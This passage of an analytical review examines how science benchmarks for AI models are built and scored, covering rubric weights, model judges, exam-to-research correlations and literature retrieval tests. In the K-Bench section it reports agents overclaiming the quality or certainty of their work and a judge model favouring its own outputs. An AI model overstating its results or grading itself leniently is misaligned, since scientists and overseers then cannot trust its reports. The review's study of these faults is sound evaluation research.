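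One published LifeSciBench task gives the model data on which genes are active at different spots in a slice of a cervical tumour. The model must sort the spots into four groups and name the main cell type in each. It must then recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies for the patient, and report how common the target proteins are inside and outside the tumour.

The printed rubric has 76 points. The analysis is worth 30, including ten for identifying two groups as tumour and ten for noticing that no group consists of immune cells. Another 21 are for naming five proteins as possible targets and giving figures for one of them, F3. The remaining 25 are for treatment, including six for suggesting the drug enfortumab vedotin while acknowledging that it is not yet an established treatment for this cancer.

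A response with full marks for the analysis and targets but none for treatment would earn 51 of the 76 points, or 67%, and fail. That seems fair, since the request was for a treatment recommendation. But according to the caption, the other four proteins also have criteria for figures, which the printed version omits. If those are also worth six points per protein, like F3's, the full rubric has 100 points and the same response would pass.

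| Part of the rubric | Printed points | Points if all five proteins are marked like F3 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the tissue | 30 | 30 |
| Possible targets | 21 | 45 |
| Treatment | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 76 | 100 |
| Score with no marks for treatment | 67% (fail) | 75% (pass) |

The result depends on the weights because points for one part can make up for a missing part. In another task, published with a complete rubric, the model must judge whether experiments on mice carrying human microglia, the brain's immune cells, are enough to support an antibody against a protein called PILRA as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The expected answer is no, but that answer earns only five of the 72 points. The other 67 are for identifying specific limitations of the experiments and the risks they leave untested. A response that listed them all but answered yes would score 93%.

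A model that recognised every limitation would probably reach the right conclusion, and the low weight does stop a bare "no" from earning much. Still, a response can pass by containing most of the expected points without making a sound decision. Long responses may also have an advantage. Liu and colleagues allow criteria that deduct points, but none of the criteria printed for these two tasks do so. Under the printed cancer rubric, a response that named the five expected proteins and 20 poor candidates would lose no points.

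Rubrics also work poorly for design tasks with many valid solutions, so rubric writers may narrow the task. One LifeSciBench cloning task asks for a plan to join three DNA fragments in order. The fragments join through matching four-letter ends, and the prompt requires each neighbour to contribute two of the letters. The first fragment ends in AA and the second begins with GC, so the only correct end between them is AAGC, which earns 2.5 points. Without the two-letter requirement, a biologist could choose other ends that would also work, and a simulator could accept them.

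The 70% pass mark is also a choice, and Liu and colleagues don't report asking scientists what share of the points would make a response acceptable. They present the scores as evidence of capability on self-contained tasks, not as an estimate of a model's effect on research.

### K-Bench: model judges and real requests

LifeSciBench's writers invented their tasks, so they could tailor a rubric to each one. K-Dense, a company that sells a scientific agent, took the requests for K-Bench from its own users and applied one general rubric to all of them. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random and kept the first message of each, with its files. They dropped the 22 that at least one model had refused, so K-Bench does not cover requests near the limits of what developers allow. In August 2026 they ran the remaining 178 on nine models, for a total of 1,602 runs. All the models used the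 same harness, with web search and a command line but without K-Dense's own databases and scientific tools.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5 each graded every run. They scored up to eight qualities from 0 to 10, including scientific accuracy, communication and honesty, and gave a separate overall score. An 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judges saw the final answer and a log of the agent's actions, but not the name of the model that produced them, and opened an average of four output files per assessment.

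The table gives the mean overall scores of the five highest-ranked models from each judge.

| Model | Judged by GPT-5.6 Sol | Judged by Qwen3.8 Max | Judged by Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.46 | 7.26 |

The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.955. But two judges scored two models above 8, the acceptable score, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored none that high. The judges differed even more on whether the scientist who made the request would be satisfied without any follow-up. The share of runs that met this standard was 22.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and 48.9% with Qwen3.8 Max.

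First place was also in doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest combined score, 8.04 against 7.61 for Claude Opus 5, but only because it ranked itself first. Brueckner and colleagues measured this self-preference by comparing how far GPT-5.6 Sol and the other two judges scored its runs above the average for the other models. The gap was 2.84 points in its own scores and 2.01 in the other judges' scores. The difference of 0.83 is about twice its lead in the combined scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second, whereas the other judges ranked it fourth. Grok 4.5, the other judge that was also being tested, favoured itself by only 0.11 points.

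The most common fault was overclaiming, which means overstating the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. The judges reported it in 31.4% of their assessments. At least one judge found it in 54.4% of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%. The rate varied between models from 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself a judge, to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

All nine models scored higher on communication than on scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. The two scales define each score differently, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other. The judges also agreed more closely on communication, where two judges' scores for the same run differed by an average of 0.59 points, compared with 1.47 on accuracy. Even so, the gap is in the same direction for every model, which suggests that a marker who read only the final answers would get too favourable an impression.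 The agent left no output file in 47.9% of runs, and those runs averaged 5.26 overall, compared with 6.68 for the rest.

No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows whether scientists would agree with the strict judge or the lenient ones about what is acceptable. No scientists attempted the tasks either, so there is no human baseline. All the authors work for K-Dense, whose product adds tools and databases to models like these, so the company has an interest in showing that models fall short without them. The requests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. K-Bench is therefore better evidence of how the models rank, apart from the disputed top places, than of how much of their work is good enough to use.

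### Whether model judges agree with experts

Besides self-preference, model judges can be swayed by the order, length and style of responses, according to studies that Brueckner and colleagues cite. Using judges from different developers reduces the effect of one model's preferences, but K-Bench shows that a strong preference can still decide a close contest.

A model judge tends to agree with people more often when it has a narrow question to answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model and human markers agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the items. The human markers were two of the paper's authors, so this is weaker evidence than a test with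 outside experts.

Even an accurate judge can make errors that change individual results. Suppose a task has 25 equally weighted criteria, and the judge has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The random error in the task's score would have a standard deviation of six percentage points, enough to move many responses across a 70% pass mark. Averaging over 750 tasks would cancel out much of this random error, but not errors that consistently favour one style or one model.

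*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges' assessments of proposed scientific laws with those of five experts. Kappa between the judges and the experts' combined view was 0.77 for whether a law had come from memory, 0.82 for its validity and 0.84 for its structure. All three figures fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. Kappa varied more for *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models clear up problems in requests for computational science, ranging from 0.47 to 0.70 on the two main measures across 80 cases.

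Research ideas are harder still to mark. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated 0.59 with the experts', slightly better than the 0.57 between the experts themselves. The model was therefore about as good a marker as another expert, but the experts' own scores shared only about a third of their variance. Experts and models both found soundness the hardest quality to agree on, and it was the only one on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. Soundness is similar to scientific accuracy, the quality K-Bench's judges disagreed on most, and it matters more to a research project than clear writing does.

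The design of a validation study can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five reviewers called 97.5% of a judge's marks reasonable, but they had seen the judge's score and reasoning first. It is easier to accept a mark as reasonable than to arrive at it independently.

Model judges that agree with each other still need to be checked against people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models score the same responses, found the rubric criteria on which the models disagreed most, and asked one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, to clarify the wording. On news summaries, this raised agreement between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect, but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. On medical conversations, the clearer wording improved neither kind of agreement. The study did not cover scientific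 research, but its result is relevant to K-Bench, whose judges could share a mistaken view of good science and still rank the models alike.

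## Whether exam scores predict scores on research tasks

Models usually score much lower on research tasks than on exams. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond but 53.7% on the materials research problems in *FrontierMat* (2026). Exam scores can still predict which models are better at research, even when research scores are low. Suppose four models score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on an exam, and 30%, 25%, 20% and 15% on research tasks. All four do badly on the research tasks, but they rank in the same order on both tests. If their research scores were instead 80%, 60%, 90% and 70%, the average would be the same on both tests, but the exam scores wouldn't help predict which model is better at research.

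A gap between average scores therefore can't show that an exam fails to predict scores on research tasks. To test that, researchers have to give the same models both the exam and the tasks, and compare the models' rankings.

### FrontierScience: one exam track and one research track

OpenAI released FrontierScience in December 2025 with an Olympiad track and a Research track. Forty-two former medallists and national team coaches wrote the Olympiad questions, which resemble those in international science contests for school students. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. Forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the Research tasks. In one task, the model must explain how changing the nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped nickel compound affects its electrons, light absorption and reactivity, and how chemists can make such changes. According to *FrontierScience*,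 each task should take a researcher at least three to five hours, but OpenAI didn't have people attempt them.

The public set has an Olympiad track of 100 questions and a Research track of 60 tasks. Nine models took both tracks without web access, and GPT-5 marked their answers. It used a ten-point rubric for the Research answers, which needed seven points to pass. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track.

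As on LifeSciBench, the result depends partly on the pass mark. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes an agent system of that name, reports both average points and pass rates for the Research track. One configuration of the system averaged 6.7 points out of ten and passed 55.0% of the tasks, while another averaged 6.9 points and passed 63.3%. OpenAI also discarded or rewrote questions that its own models answered well, which lowered scores on both tracks by an unknown amount.

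The rankings are more informative. The table gives scores for five of the nine models, taken from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* and AI CERTS's *OpenAI Benchmark Shows Model Capability with 77% Olympiad Score*. The Research score for Gemini 3 Pro comes only from AI CERTS, a company that sells certifications, so it's less certain than the other scores.

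| Model | Olympiad (%) | Research (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4 | 17.5 |
| Grok 4 | 66.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | under 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

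ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Gemini 3 Pro falls from second on the Olympiad track to fourth on the Research track, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each move up one place. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. This suggests that Olympiad rank predicts Research rank fairly well, but with only five models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

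The Research track has only 60 tasks, which adds more uncertainty. OpenAI ran the track 30 times per model, which evens out variation between runs but not the effect of which tasks the writers supplied. For a score of 25%, the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as large as 5.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are only 5.1 points apart. If Gemini had passed four more tasks, the two rankings would have matched exactly, for a correlation of 1. If Claude had passed five more, it would have overtaken GPT-5.2 and the correlation would have been 0.5.

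OpenAI's part in the test could also have affected the ranking. *FrontierScience* warns that filtering questions against OpenAI's models probably biased the benchmark against them. But an OpenAI model also marked the answers, and K-Bench showed how much a judge can favour models from its own family.

More computation raised GPT-5.2's scores on both tracks, from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad track and from 18% to 25% on the Research track. But OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on the Research track at high reasoning effort than at medium, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.1 scored about 19% on that track, below the 25% of its predecessor, GPT-5. Newer models and more computation usually help, but differences of a few points on the Research track are hard to interpret.

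The Research track is also rather like an exam. Its tasks are self-contained text with a prepared rubric, and they don't require the model to choose a problem or run an experiment. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes the benchmark as narrow and calls new discoveries the most important measure of a model's scientific ability. Olympiad scores probably predict performance on a complete project less well than they predict scores on these tasks.

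### Newer scores on the Research track

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports scores for three of the company's models on the Research track and two exams. On the Research track, GPT-5.2 scored 25.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 33.0% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 36.7%. The models rank in the same order on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, with scores of 34.5%, 39.8% and 42.7%. The order is also the same on GPQA Diamond, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are only 0.4 points apart, which is less than one question. A saturated exam can't reflect an eight-point improvement in research scores, even if it measures an ability that research requires.

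Comparisons across companies are less clear. *Apodex 1.1* includes results on the Research track and Humanity's Last Exam for three outside models and three versions of Apodex, including an agent-team version in which a main agent can delegate work to other agents.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (%) | FrontierScience Research (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apodex 1.1, agent team | 56.1 | 63.3 |
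| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.7 | 20.0 |
| Apodex 1.1, single agent | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 16.7 |
| Apodex 1.0 | 49.0 | 28.3 |

The rank correlation between exam scores and research scores is 0.54. The exam scores span only about seven points, while the research scores span almost 47. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and the single-agent Apodex 1.1 are 1.5 points apart on the exam and 35 points apart on the Research track.

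This comparison isn't fair, however, because Apodex could use tools on the Research track, while OpenAI's original tests of other companies' models didn't allow web access. The report doesn't mention re-running the outside models on the track, so their scores may come from several different setups. Still, the difference is large enough to make it risky to predict one company's research score from another's exam result.

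Training can also raise research scores in a single field. *FrontierMat* describes a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, adapted to materials science. The adaptation raised the model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's. A general exam taken before the adaptation would not have reflected this improvement, and one taken afterwards might reflect little of it.

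Olympiad questions are getting too easy to separate the best models. According to *ScienceArena* (2026), the strongest models score at gold-medal level on recent physics, chemistry and biology olympiads. They beat the human winner's score in physics and biology, though not on the hardest chemistry problems.

### Questions from research projects, and the projects themselves

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, started from research projects, whereas FrontierScience's makers asked scientists for difficult problems. Experts broke the projects down into 43 recurring scenarios, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum, and collected 1,125 questions about them. The questions came from experts and from templates filled with open data. Eight projects were also run in full, though only on a computer, so this is one of the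 few studies that can compare answers to questions with progress on the projects behind those questions.

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. On the project-based questions it scored 0.69 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics. Both tests use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so the format can't explain the gap. The scores differ partly because some of the project-based scenarios involve work that even experts wouldn't attempt without software, such as inferring a metal compound's electronic state from its structure alone.

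The averages hide large differences between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule but only 0.23 on working out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. A chemist who needed help with spectra would learn little from the model's overall chemistry score and even less from its GPQA score.

The best models from four companies tended to do well or badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across scenarios was above 0.8. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data may be the reason. Models that share strengths and weaknesses are less likely to change rank from one task to another, so a general exam's ranking of them is more likely to hold on other tasks.

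In each round of a project, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a program evaluated them. The model then tried to improve on the best candidates in the next round. The main comparison included four models, plus a conventional method for each project.

Question scores and project results often agreed. Top models did well on questions about algebra and molecular properties, and on projects to find equations that fit data and to improve organic molecules. They did badly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most failed to beat a standard search algorithm on a project in that area.

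Two projects broke the pattern, with results that didn't match the models' scores on related questions. In one, the models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for those whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. They had scored poorly on questions about such compounds, yet three models found the best compound within 100 suggestions. In the other, the models had to plan a complete series of reactions for making a molecule. Strong models had scored well on questions about individual reactions, but they often proposed invalid steps and couldn't beat conventional planning software. GPT-4o, an older model that scored near zero on FrontierScience's Research track, did best of the language models.

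The structure of the two projects may explain both surprises. In a search for the best compound, researchers can discard bad suggestions and keep good ones. If only one suggestion in ten were useful, 100 independent suggestions would almost certainly include at least one useful one. In a synthesis plan, by contrast, every step has to work. If a model got each step right 85% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step plan would succeed only 44% of the time. An exam score is an average over separate questions, so it can underestimate how well a model will do on a search and overestimate how well it will do on a multi-step plan.

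No model led on all eight projects. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than its rivals on questions but came first or second on nearly every project where reasoning helped. Song and colleagues conclude that question scores only partly predict project performance.

That conclusion fits the cases they describe, but the evidence comes from a few models and one search method, and it includes no overall correlation between question and project scores. Some question scores are also imprecise. The set has only ten questions on the properties of metal compounds, and a score of 30% on ten questions has a standard error of more than 14 percentage points. The projects tested proposals by computation alone, so they don't show how the models would do if they had to make the compounds.

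### Models of general ability

Comparing every exam with every research task would take a very large number of runs, so statisticians can instead test whether scores on many benchmarks reflect one general ability. If they do, and research tasks depend on the same ability, exam scores should predict research scores even though exam questions look nothing like research.

Psychologists developed factor analysis for this purpose after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In its simplest form, the method treats each score as

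score = loading × general ability + everything else.

A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores reflect the general ability. If scores and ability are standardized, and the parts of the scores that the ability doesn't explain are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, an exam with a loading of 0.9 and a research benchmark with a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. A much higher correlation would suggest that the two also share something more specific, such as a need for chemistry knowledge or a similar answer format.

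Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to a leaderboard of recent models. The twelve benchmarks with enough data included GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and four tests of professional or agentic work, such as GDPval. The complete data covered 96 configurations, counting one model at two effort settings as two. On average, pairs of benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. This is strong evidence that exam scores can rank a broad range of models on other kinds of work, though none of the twelve benchmarks involved a complete scientific project.

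One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor, which may reflect real progress, since newer models are better at most things. But scores on two tests can correlate strongly just because both rise with each generation of models, and such a correlation is little help in comparing two models released in the same month. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the shared variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%.

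Zhu then hid the scores on one work benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 with each benchmark's scores scaled to a variance of 1. This was true for the linear methods that fitted best, but methods based on decision trees predicted better with one factor. The work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor, so the extra factors seem to capture smaller differences across all twelve benchmarks.

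Zhu also reports that, on the older leaderboard where Kearns linked the main factor to model size, a single factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities" statistical model that separates size from ability. In it, an AI model's size partly predicts its abilities, which in turn predict its scores, with some measurement error. On benchmarks that Kearns had left out when fitting it, this approach predicted scores more accurately than one that ignored measurement error.

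Epoch AI publishes a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the 41, so a simple average would reward those that took the easy ones. The index instead estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), relates them by an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

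expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The curve shows how one ability can produce very different scores on exams and research tasks. Suppose both benchmarks have *a* = 1, and a model's capability starts two units above the exam's difficulty and two units below that of the research tasks. If its capability then improves by two units, its exam score rises from 88% to 98% and its research score rises from 12% to 50%. GPT-5.2's scores of 77% and 25% on FrontierScience are consistent with this account but don't prove it.

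Critics object to treating such a scale as a direct measure of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. The modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step, so a ten-point rise needn't mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The post also argues that benchmarks aren't independent of the models, because people choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills instead of one, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Earlier studies that Zhu cites found between one and eight factors, depending on the data and the rule for choosing how many to keep.

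If science exam scores predict research scores mainly because both reflect a general ability, a coding test might predict research scores just as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether common-sense tests improved predictions for models from unfamiliar families when model size and scores on general tests, including GPQA Diamond, were already known. The results were mixed. Revised versions of the common-sense tests ranked models mostly as the originals did and predicted scores on other tasks no better. The same method would show whether a hard science exam adds anything specific to science.

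### Comparing only the best models

Across the five models in FrontierScience, the rank correlation between Olympiad and research scores was 0.7. It falls to 0.4 without GPT-4o, which scored far below the other four on both tracks. Removing GPT-4o also reduces the standard deviation of the Olympiad scores from about 27 points to five.

This effect is called range restriction. Let *R* be the correlation in a whole population, and let *u* be the standard deviation of exam scores in a selected group divided by that in the population. If selection was on the exam score, the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation within the group will be

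*r* = *uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²).

If the true correlation is 0.6 and a group's exam scores vary only 40% as much as the population's, the correlation within the group is (0.4 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.0576), or about 0.29. The same rule still predicts research scores from exam scores, but the differences in exam scores within the group are small compared with everything else that affects research scores.

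A laboratory choosing among this month's three best models is usually comparing exam scores only a few points apart. The exam may show very reliably that all three would beat a model from 2024 and still be almost useless for choosing among them. Likewise, a weak correlation between exam scores and research-task scores among the leading models doesn't show that exam scores were a poor guide to progress over several years.

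Graduate schools face a similar problem, because they see the research careers of only the students they admit. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, studied doctoral students at the University of North Carolina. Scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a standard admission test in the United States, did not predict how many first-author papers the students published. The university had used the scores to choose these students, which could have weakened the relationship between scores and publications among them.

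Range restriction probably isn't the whole explanation. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results from many earlier studies and corrected for range restriction. The GRE's general verbal and quantitative sections still correlated only about 0.1 with research productivity, and its subject tests about 0.2. Correlations with graduate school grades were higher, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

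### Why the human evidence may not apply to models

The low human correlations measure something different from the benchmark studies, so they don't settle the matter against exams. A student's publications accumulate over years and depend on the supervisor, the project, motivation and luck. FrontierScience measures how well a model answers a question in one sitting. Its Research track is much closer to another exam than to a publication record, so a higher correlation would not be surprising. If someone followed models through years of real projects, the correlation might fall towards the human figures.

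Exam scores might also predict less about models than about people. A person who can answer graduate chemistry questions has usually spent years in lectures and laboratories, where they also learned to handle equipment and recognise a suspicious result. A model can learn the answers from text without that experience. Developers can also train models on large amounts of exam-like material, and no student could practise on that much without learning other things about the work.

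Differences in model size could instead raise the correlation between exam scores and research scores. Kearns points out that human populations have nothing like the scaling laws of language models, by which performance improves predictably with more parameters, data and computation. A collection of models can include some that are thousands of times larger than others, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Correlations in such a collection can therefore be far higher than among applicants to a graduate school, even if they shrink among a few similar models.

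Models are less independent of one another than students are. Zhu's 96 configurations include the same models at different effort settings, and models from one company often share training data and methods. Three versions of Apodex make up half the rows in the comparison with Humanity's Last Exam. Treating such results as separate observations makes a correlation look more certain than it is. A change in one company's training could also alter the relationship between exam and research scores for all its models at once.

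## Testing whether a model can find and read the evidence

The models that took FrontierScience had no web access, and each task came as self-contained text. Scientists usually look up papers, query databases and open supplementary files, and much of their skill lies in knowing where to look. A retrieval-grounded evaluation requires a model to find and use sources instead of answering from memory. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* argues that many real scientific tasks require reading papers and querying databases, which older benchmarks left out.

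Besides realism, another reason to test whether a model can find and read evidence is that nobody can trace an answer from memory to a source, so a reader can't tell a remembered measurement from an invented one. A model that relies on memory will also keep giving the old answer if researchers publish a better measurement or retract a paper after its training data end. An exam with a fixed answer key can even reward this, because if the key is as old as the training data, an up-to-date answer will be marked wrong.

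### From LitQA to LABBench2

In 2023 Lála and colleagues described PaperQA, an agent that answers scientific questions from papers it retrieves, and tested it on a question set called LitQA. LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks, included an expanded version called LitQA2. Each LitQA2 question required finding a particular paper and reading its full text. Other parts of LAB-Bench covered figures, tables, supplementary files, databases, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences.

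LAB-Bench kept its tasks simpler to suit the models of its time. All its questions were multiple choice, and questions about a figure included it as an image, so the model only had to read the figure and pick an option. Within two years, models had approached the maximum score or passed human scores on several parts.

Edison Scientific, which builds research agents, released a harder successor, *LABBench2*, in February 2026. The announcement listed 1,892 tasks, and the paper published in May lists 1,912. The questions are no longer multiple choice. A model grades most answers, and programs check tasks such as designing DNA sequences. The table gives the best score in each family on the *LABBench2* leaderboard, which Edison's *Benchmarks* page dates to 23 March 2026.

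| Family | What the model must do | Tasks | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialQA | Find a clinical trial and answer from its record | 120 | 93.3 |
| PatentQA | Find a patent and answer from its text | 121 | 90.9 |
| SourceQuality | Explain why experts rejected a study | 150 | 90.0 |
| LitQA3 | Find a paper and answer from its full text | 168 | 85.1 |
| TableQA2 | Answer from a table in a paper | 300 | 70.0 (paper to be found) |
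| ProtocolQA2 | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 125 | 61.6 |
| DbQA2 | Find a record in a scientific database | 86 | 45.3 |
| SeqQA2 | Analyse or design biological sequences | 400 | 44.2 |
| FigQA2 | Answer from a figure in a paper | 303 | 42.6 (paper to be found) |
| SuppQA2 | Answer from a paper's supplementary files | 125 | 36.8 |
| CloningQA | Design a complete cloning protocol | 14 | 35.7 |

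Contractors who held or were studying for PhDs in biology and related fields wrote most of the literature questions. They had to make sure that each one could be answered only from the intended source, so a question about a figure should be impossible to answer from the main text. Reviewers checked this and whether each question gave enough information to identify the source.

The SourceQuality questions come from 100 systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question and record why the expert reviewers excluded some of them. The model receives the research question and an excluded study, and must give the reviewers' reason for excluding it. The best score is 90%, but the prompt includes the fact that the reviewers rejected the study, so a high score doesn't show that a model would notice a weak study by itself while searching.

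For the database questions, Edison's team used a language model to list the sources of the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints. Experts edited the list and added to it, and the final version had 43 databases. Models did badly on these questions even with web search. *LABBench2* points to the work they require, such as learning how each database organises its records and telling apart entries with similar names.

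Questions about supplementary files were harder still. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score on both kinds of question, with 85.1% on those about a paper's full text and 36.8% on those about supplements. Both kinds require finding the right paper, so most of the difference probably arises after the model has found it. Supplements come as PDFs, spreadsheets, images and other formats, and the paper suggests that this variety is the main obstacle.

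### Scores with and without tools

Edison ran each model without tools and then with web search and code execution. The table gives average scores across the parts of the benchmark, with each version of the figure and table questions counted as a separate part.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 60.9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2 | 58.3 | 20.1 |
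| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9 | 51.9 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5 | 47.1 | 14.6 |

Tools changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth of the five models without tools and first with them. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.3, though five models are too few for a precise estimate. Someone choosing a literature assistant from the scores without tools would have picked Gemini 3 Pro, which came third once the models could search.

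The gains may not come from tools alone. The leaderboard labels only the tool runs "high", which probably refers to reasoning effort. The tool runs also cover only 14 of the benchmark's 15 parts. The missing part can't explain GPT-5.2's improvement, since even with a zero on that part, it would score 22 points higher than it did without tools.

Scores on LABBench2 were 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching families of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the family. *LABBench2* attributes the drop to more realistic tasks, including the need to find sources and to write an answer instead of choosing from options. The benchmark introduced these changes together, so the drop doesn't show how much the need to find sources lowered scores. Removing the options would lower scores by itself, because models could no longer gain points by guessing.

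### Which step fails

The figure and table questions separate the steps better, because LABBench2 asks each of them in three ways. In the first version, the model receives an image of the figure. In the second, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and must locate the figure. In the third and hardest, it must also find the paper. All three versions require a written answer, so guessing among options can't explain differences in scores between them.

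Suppose a model has a 70% chance of finding the right paper, a 70% chance of locating the right figure in that paper, and an 85% chance of reading the figure correctly. It will correctly answer about 42% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85) of the questions that require all three steps. The table compares this invented model with GPT-5.2, which had the best score on every version of the figure questions.

| Version | Steps required | Invented model (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
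|---|---|---|---|
| Image given | Read | 85.0 | 66.3 |
| Paper given | Locate and read | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| Paper to be found | Find, locate and read | 41.7 | 42.6 |

Dividing each score by the one above it gives the chance of completing the added step. For the invented model, 59.5/85 and 41.7/59.5 recover the two chances of 0.7. GPT-5.2's chance of reading the figure is its score on the image version, 0.66. Its chance of locating the figure is 64.4/66.3 = 0.97, and its chance of finding the paper is 42.6/64.4 = 0.66.

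The two models have almost equal overall scores but need different improvements. A perfect search would raise GPT-5.2 from 43% to 64%, and perfect reading would help about as much. Getting better at locating figures would add only about one point, while perfect locating would add 18 points for the invented model. A developer who saw only the hardest version of the test couldn't tell which skill to work on.

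The method assumes that a model can't answer without the source and that the evidence is no easier to read in the papers it finds than in the ones it misses. It's also imprecise with so few questions. GPT-5.2's scores correspond to 67, 65 and 43 correct answers out of 101, so its estimated weakness at locating figures comes from a difference of two questions.

The step that fails may also involve more than finding the paper. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 85% of the LitQA3 questions, which would be very unlikely if it found only two-thirds of the papers. Perhaps these models usually find the right paper but get only its text, without the figures. That would fit with *LABBench2*, which concludes that models can now retrieve papers fairly reliably but still struggle to extract the information inside them.

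Table questions follow a similar pattern. The best score is 95% when the model is given an image, 88% when it is given the whole paper and 70% when it has to find the paper. Each score came from a different model, so the ratio between any two doesn't describe a single model's performance.

Edison also varied how models received the DNA sequences in its molecular biology tasks. Models did about equally well whether the sequence was in the prompt or in a file they could open, but they did very poorly when they had to retrieve it from a database. A biologist who pastes in a sequence may therefore get much better help than one who gives only the gene's name.

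### Scores since the paper

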